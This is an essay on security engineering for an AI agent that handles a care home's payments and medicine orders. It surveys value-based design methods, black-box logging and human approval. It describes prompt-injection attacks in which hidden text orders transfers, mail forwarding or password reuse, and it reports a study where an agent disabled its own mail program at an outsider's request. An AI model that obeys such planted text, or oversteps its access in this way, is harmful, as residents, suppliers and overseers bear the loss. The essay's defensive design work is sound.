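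*Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) examined conflicts between securing medical implants and keeping them safe and useful. A pacemaker that accepts commands from anybody nearby is open to attack, but one that requires a password could shut out an emergency doctor whose patient is unconscious.

*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews in which 13 people with implanted heart devices evaluated mock-ups of eight security systems. Schneier's *Security for Implantable Medical Devices* quotes the main finding, that patients did not want some technically workable systems. They were concerned about safety, but also about self-image and unwanted cultural and historical associations, which an engineer working alone would probably not have considered. Thirteen interviews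 are enough to show that such objections exist, though not how common they are.

The method gives designers an account of the people affected, their values and the conflicts between them, but designers still make the decisions themselves. Critics object that the method has no clear procedure for identifying stakeholders, and that finding out what people value does not establish what is right.

### The IEEE 7000 standard

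The engineering association IEEE approved a stricter procedure, the IEEE 7000 standard, in June 2021. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair.

A team starts with a description of the planned system and consults a broad group of people whom the system may affect. The team asks three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. What good and bad effects would the system have if it were widely used? How would it affect users' character in the long run? Which values do the team members consider so important that they want to preserve them in society? If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question from it. Students identified 54 ways in which a Vienna telemedicine start-up's platform might harm values and 63 in which it might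 promote them.

The team groups the answers under core values and uses law and philosophy to fill gaps. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. The team turns each value into an "ethical value requirement", with a testable threshold where possible. Engineers identify what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and choose a control for each threat. For high-risk systems, they also estimate likelihood and damage, and record the residual risk. A numbered register links every control to the value it supports.

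In the care home, the core value might be residents' health, and an uninterrupted supply of medicine might be one part of it. The requirement would be that every resident gets each prescribed dose even when the agent is off. An emptied bank account is one threat to this requirement, and a separate fund for medicines is a control against that threat. If an accountant later wants to close the fund, she can check the register to see whose health depends on it.

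Some requirements have little to do with software. A home that plans to order medicines by hand during a failure has to employ enough people to do it.

The ranking is the weak point because participants rank values by their importance to the organisation, which gives the home's executives a large say in how much a resident's health counts. The standard's criteria restrict the executives somewhat, since the organisation may not use people merely as a means and must consider existing ethical guidelines. But Spiekermann and Winkler report that managers at a telemedicine company were reluctant to change its aims once they had fixed the product's business purpose.

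They also claim, based on their own case studies, that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development. Detecting more harms does not by itself make anyone safer. In an earlier article, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), they acknowledged that it is hard to measure how ethical a system is. Testing whether a system meets each requirement does not show whether the team chose the right requirements.

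### Ethics assurance arguments

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for use in a particular setting. A safety case is an assurance case for safety, and Britain adopted safety cases for its offshore industry after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to ethics, with a self-driving taxi service as its example.

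The top-level claim is that the system is ethically acceptable for its intended use, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Three supporting arguments cover benefits, unjustified harm and human autonomy. Each results in a matrix showing what each affected group gains, what risk it still faces, or how the system limits its members' control over their lives.

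A team then uses the matrices to judge whether the distribution is fair. No group may bear only risk. People who gain very little from bearing a risk must receive more benefit or compensation, and the system may not unduly restrict their autonomy. The team also checks that the system would not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss and adjust what remains until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. If the team cannot remove a forbidden combination of roles, Porter and colleagues assume deploying the system would be unacceptable.

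This would rule out the care home's original plan, because the pharmacy's other customers bore the risk of a break-in and gained nothing from the agent. Taken literally, it would also rule out every later plan, since no safeguard reduces the customers' risk to zero. It is more sensible to ignore a risk no greater than the one the pharmacy's customers already pose to one another. Porter and colleagues leave open how much residual risk is tolerable for non-physical harms such as loss of privacy.

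A team could use IEEE 7000 to derive requirements before building a system, then use an assurance argument to check whether those requirements together make the system acceptable.

### Six requirements for the care home

The table applies these methods to the care home, using invented amounts. It starts with the people affected, then uses abuse cases to find ways someone could deliberately hurt them.

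| Affected person | Harm | How someone could cause it | Requirement | Test | Residual risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and staff | The home cannot pay for care or wages | Hidden text orders a transfer of the whole balance | The bank refuses any payment by the agent over $2,000, or over $5,000 in total per day | Request $2,001, then four payments of $1,500 | A thief takes $5,000 a day until staff notice | The owners, if they can replace the money |
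| Food supplier | Its bill goes unpaid | A false invoice gives a new bank account | Before the bank adds an account, a person calls the supplier on a number already on file | Send invoices with changed account details | The thief also controls the supplier's telephone | The owners, who still owe the bill |
| Residents and their families | Strangers read medical letters | Hidden text tells the agent to forward its mail | Medical letters go to a mailbox the agent cannot open | Try to open a marked letter from the agent's account | A doctor writes to the wrong address | Each resident or her legal representative |
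| Resident with a heart condition | She misses her tablets | A thief empties the account, or someone triggers an alarm so that staff switch the agent off | Every resident gets each dose for seven days with the agent off | Switch the agent off without warning for a week and check every dose | The pharmacy and the home's reserve fail together | The resident or her legal representative, with medical advice |
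| The pharmacy and its other customers | Orders arrive late | Hidden text tells the agent to use a password from an old email | The agent can sign in only to listed services, with credentials issued to it | Leave a decoy password in the mailbox beside an urgent order | A listed service has a flaw that the agent exploits | The pharmacy for itself; a regulator for its customers |
| Anyone harmed | Nobody can find out what happened | An intruder changes or deletes records | A tamper-evident log outside the agent's control records every action | Alter one entry, delete another and remove the last hour | An intruder erases the latest ten minutes | The owners, with an independent auditor's agreement |

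The daily payment limit depends on how much stolen money the home could replace. Suppose the home has $30,000 in reserve and nobody checks the account over a four-day holiday weekend. A thief could take the full limit on each of the four days, so the home could replace the money only if the limit were $7,500 or less. A limit of $5,000 leaves a margin, provided it covers the ordinary bills.

None of the six requirements depends on the agent recognising hidden instructions, because a test could only estimate how often it would miss them. The requirements assume an attacker already controls the agent, and systems outside it, such as the bank and the mail server, enforce them. Testers can therefore replace the model with a short program that tries every forbidden action. If the bank accepts a payment of $2,001, the system fails, however well the model resists injection. The decoy password also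 tests the agent's own behaviour, but passing that test is weaker evidence, because the agent may behave differently next time.

Managers usually accept residual risk on behalf of their organisation. The owners can accept a risk to money they can replace, but they cannot accept a risk to a resident's heart. That decision belongs to the resident if she understands the risk, and otherwise to her legal representative. Researchers have begun to study such decisions, and *Beyond Clinical Risk* (2026) describes an experiment on informed consent to the cybersecurity risks of connected medical devices. Consent also requires an alternative, so the home should order medicines by hand for a resident who refuses.

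The pharmacy's customers are harder to ask for consent. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy regulator can consent on people's behalf when getting their own consent is not feasible. If the home cannot find a regulator willing to do this, it should either make the risk negligible or give up the plan.

### Keeping medicines arriving during a shutdown

When security staff suspect a hijacking, they usually cut the system off and freeze its accounts. This limits the loss of money and data. In the care home, it could also cause the worst harm listed in the table, because the agent orders the medicines.

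Suppose the alarm goes off ten times a year, nine of those alarms are false, and staff need two days to investigate each one. A full shutdown each time would stop medicine orders for 20 days a year, 18 of them because of false alarms. Someone who wanted to hurt the residents could do it by setting off the alarm, without hijacking the agent.

An analyst who ranked threats by the operator's losses might accept this, because a missed dose costs the home little unless the family sues. Ranking harm to residents above those losses changes the design. The home would still freeze ordinary payments, but it would keep a separate account with a week's medicine money. That account could pay only the usual pharmacy, and only for drugs residents already have on prescription. Staff could place the orders by telephone, and the home would keep a week's reserve of the most important tablets.

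A security engineer would see a payment channel that stays open during an intrusion as a weakness, because an intruder might use it to order duplicates and waste the money. That risk is a good reason to keep the channel narrow, but not to close it, because the home would lose at most a week's medicine budget and the residents would be protected from both the attack and the response to it.

### When a moral rule becomes a target

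Some researchers have tried to build moral rules into machines. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how easily someone with access to the code can reverse such a rule. The experiment used two humanoid robots. One stood in for a person who had to walk to one of two positions without knowing which was correct, and the other was a helper that had the answer.

About once a second, the helper's software compared five actions: doing nothing, walking to either position, or pointing to either position. It predicted where each action would leave both robots, then scored the result for each robot as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* was the robot's final distance from the wrong position. A robot that ended up far from the wrong position scored close to 1. The helper chose between actions by a total score *q*, which it calculated from the person's score *q*ₕ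 or its own score *q*ₑ, and changing one line of code produced three different versions of the helper.

| Version | Total score | What the helper did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q* = *q*ₕ | Pointed to the correct position when the person headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q* = *q*ₑ | Went to the correct position itself, whatever the person did |
| Aggressive | *q* = −*q*ₕ | Pointed to the wrong position when the person headed for the correct one |

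The researchers edited their own code, so the experiment does not show that an outsider could have changed it. Although robots without moral rules can also do harm, the aggressive robot needed predictions of the person's actions and information about what was good for her, and the researchers had already built both into the ethical robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. They are right about designers, who can leave the check out. The check would be more useful against hackers, since the 2015 Jeep takeover succeeded partly because the car did not verify the origin of new software.

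Mathematical proof has a similar limit. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, an automated search through the states a program can reach, to verify that their model of an ethical robot kept people from harm when it could. Such a proof does not apply to a copy that somebody has since altered. The method also takes moral priorities as given. The program ranked individuals first and then outcomes, which the researchers considered too simple for conflicts such as the one between privacy and reporting in the home.

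The behaviour of today's AI agents does not depend on one line of code, but their rules can be easier to access than code. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues let agents edit the text files that held their operating instructions, so an outsider might change an agent's rules just by talking to it. The care home should store the instructions where the agent can read but not alter them.

An attacker can also exploit a good rule without changing it. In the same study, an agent disabled its own mail program after an outsider asked it to protect a secret. If the care home tells its agent never to let a resident go without medicine, a thief can write that a resident's tablets will stop tonight unless the home pays a new account. The more weight the agent gives to the rule, the better the trick works. An emergency should therefore prompt the agent to involve a person quickly, but should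 never allow it to make a larger payment or pay a new recipient.

### An ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They considered it essential for discovering why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible, and thought the public was unlikely to trust such systems without it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that if a robot has built-in moral rules, the recorder should store the internal states of its ethical reasoning before the accident.

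*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The box can store timestamped records of sensor readings, movements, commands, and decisions with the reasons for them. Data passes only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. The box must also contain the name and contact details of a responsible person, which would make it easier for the resident's family to find that person.

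The draft is better suited to accidents than to attacks. The field for decisions and reasons is optional, so a robot could comply without recording them. The checksum on each record is not cryptographic, so an intruder can forge it. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Suppose a box holds 100,000 records and normally receives 2,000 a day, so it keeps 50 days of history. An intruder who generated ten trivial records a second could overwrite all of it in under three hours.

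The care home's log needs to reveal deliberate changes. One common method is to chain the entries. For each entry, software computes a code *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ), where *h*ₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous entry. H is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code and makes it infeasible to find another text with the same code. Changing one entry therefore changes every later code.

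An intruder who controlled the log could recompute all the codes, so the home would send the latest code to an outside auditor every ten minutes. A rewritten history would then no longer match the auditor's copies. This would make the log tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. An intruder could still destroy entries, but could hide this only for entries made since the home last sent a code.

The log should record what the agent read and what the software actually did, because a language model's explanation of its own actions may be false. Even an accurate log will not explain everything. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues treat the black box as one source of evidence in a wider investigation.

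### What recent standards contain

Recent security standards for AI contain many technical controls but little ethical reasoning. The UK government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI used the code's thirteen principles in a technical specification that spring, and later in a European standard, EN 304 223. These documents cover AI systems in general, and most of their provisions concern practices like protecting data, checking suppliers, testing and monitoring.

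Two of the principles come closer to ethics. One, on human responsibility, is that developers should design systems that people can oversee. The other covers communication with users and others affected, including help for them after a security incident. But the principles do not rank harm to outsiders above the operator's losses, or give outsiders a say in whether to accept residual risk.

In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities are agents' identity, authorisation and security, which are mainly technical. In August 2025 NIST had proposed sets of controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents, based on its general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's stated purpose is to protect individuals and other organisations as well as the operator. That is an ethical reason for the controls,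 but it does not tell an engineer how to choose between these parties.

IEEE 7000 helps a team decide which values matter, but its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that respect values such as fairness and privacy. Its use is voluntary, and a notice in the international edition warns that IEEE standards do not guarantee security. The care home's developer would need IEEE 7000 to decide where the limits should go and the security standards to enforce them.

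### Whether the methods become checklists

Organisations can complete all this paperwork without thinking about what it is for. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case had become a tick-box exercise.

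Even a sensible list of values can narrow what people look for. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group read a list of accepted values first and concluded that privacy was the most important ethical issue. Another skipped the list, talked to customers, and found that they cared most about getting help. The comparison is weak evidence about lists, because the second group also visited the shop, but it is a good argument for talking to the people affected.

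A 2009 study in eight hospitals reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a surgical safety checklist. But a study of 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists found no significant fall in deaths. This may be because staff in Ontario used the checklists less thoroughly, though neither study establishes this.

Porter and colleagues describe their template as a starting point for deliberation and warn against working through it uncritically, but a busy company can easily ignore that advice. Attaching a test to each requirement gives stronger protection. A care home that has filled in every cell of its table still fails the test if a resident misses a dose while the agent is off. Outsiders should choose some of the tests, since the home's own staff may avoid the awkward ones, and the home should repeat them whenever the supplier changes the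 model.

### Approval by habit

The care home's plan still relies on a person to approve new accounts. Happe and colleagues call human approval "a safety measure, not a security one". Approval lets a well-meaning operator prevent accidental harm, but it doesn't stop a malicious one from approving an attack. A dishonest manager could invent a supplier and approve its account herself, so the home should require a second person to confirm each new account.

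Well-meaning people may also stop reading what they approve. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable. But people who see many irrelevant alerts can get into the habit of dismissing them without reading them.

Better design may make users more likely to heed security warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so design may explain only part of the gap.

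A manager who approves 80 payments a day sees about 20,000 in a working year, so she has little reason to expect any given one to be fraudulent. If she approves only new accounts, and there are two a week, she sees about 100 a year. Calling the supplier also gives her information that does not come from the agent, unlike checking the same screen again.

The home can test its approval process as well as its software. Airport scanners sometimes insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to check whether staff notice them. The home could occasionally send its manager a fake account change to approve. If she approved three out of ten, the home should assume that her review stops about 70% of such frauds and rely on the payment limit to contain losses from the rest. It should tell her about the tests in advance and, if she does poorly, change her workload or the approval screen before blaming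 her.

The home must also decide what happens when nobody answers a request. Security engineers recommend fail-safe defaults, so a payment to a new account should wait until someone approves it. Medicines need the opposite default, so routine orders should go ahead unless someone has a reason to stop them.
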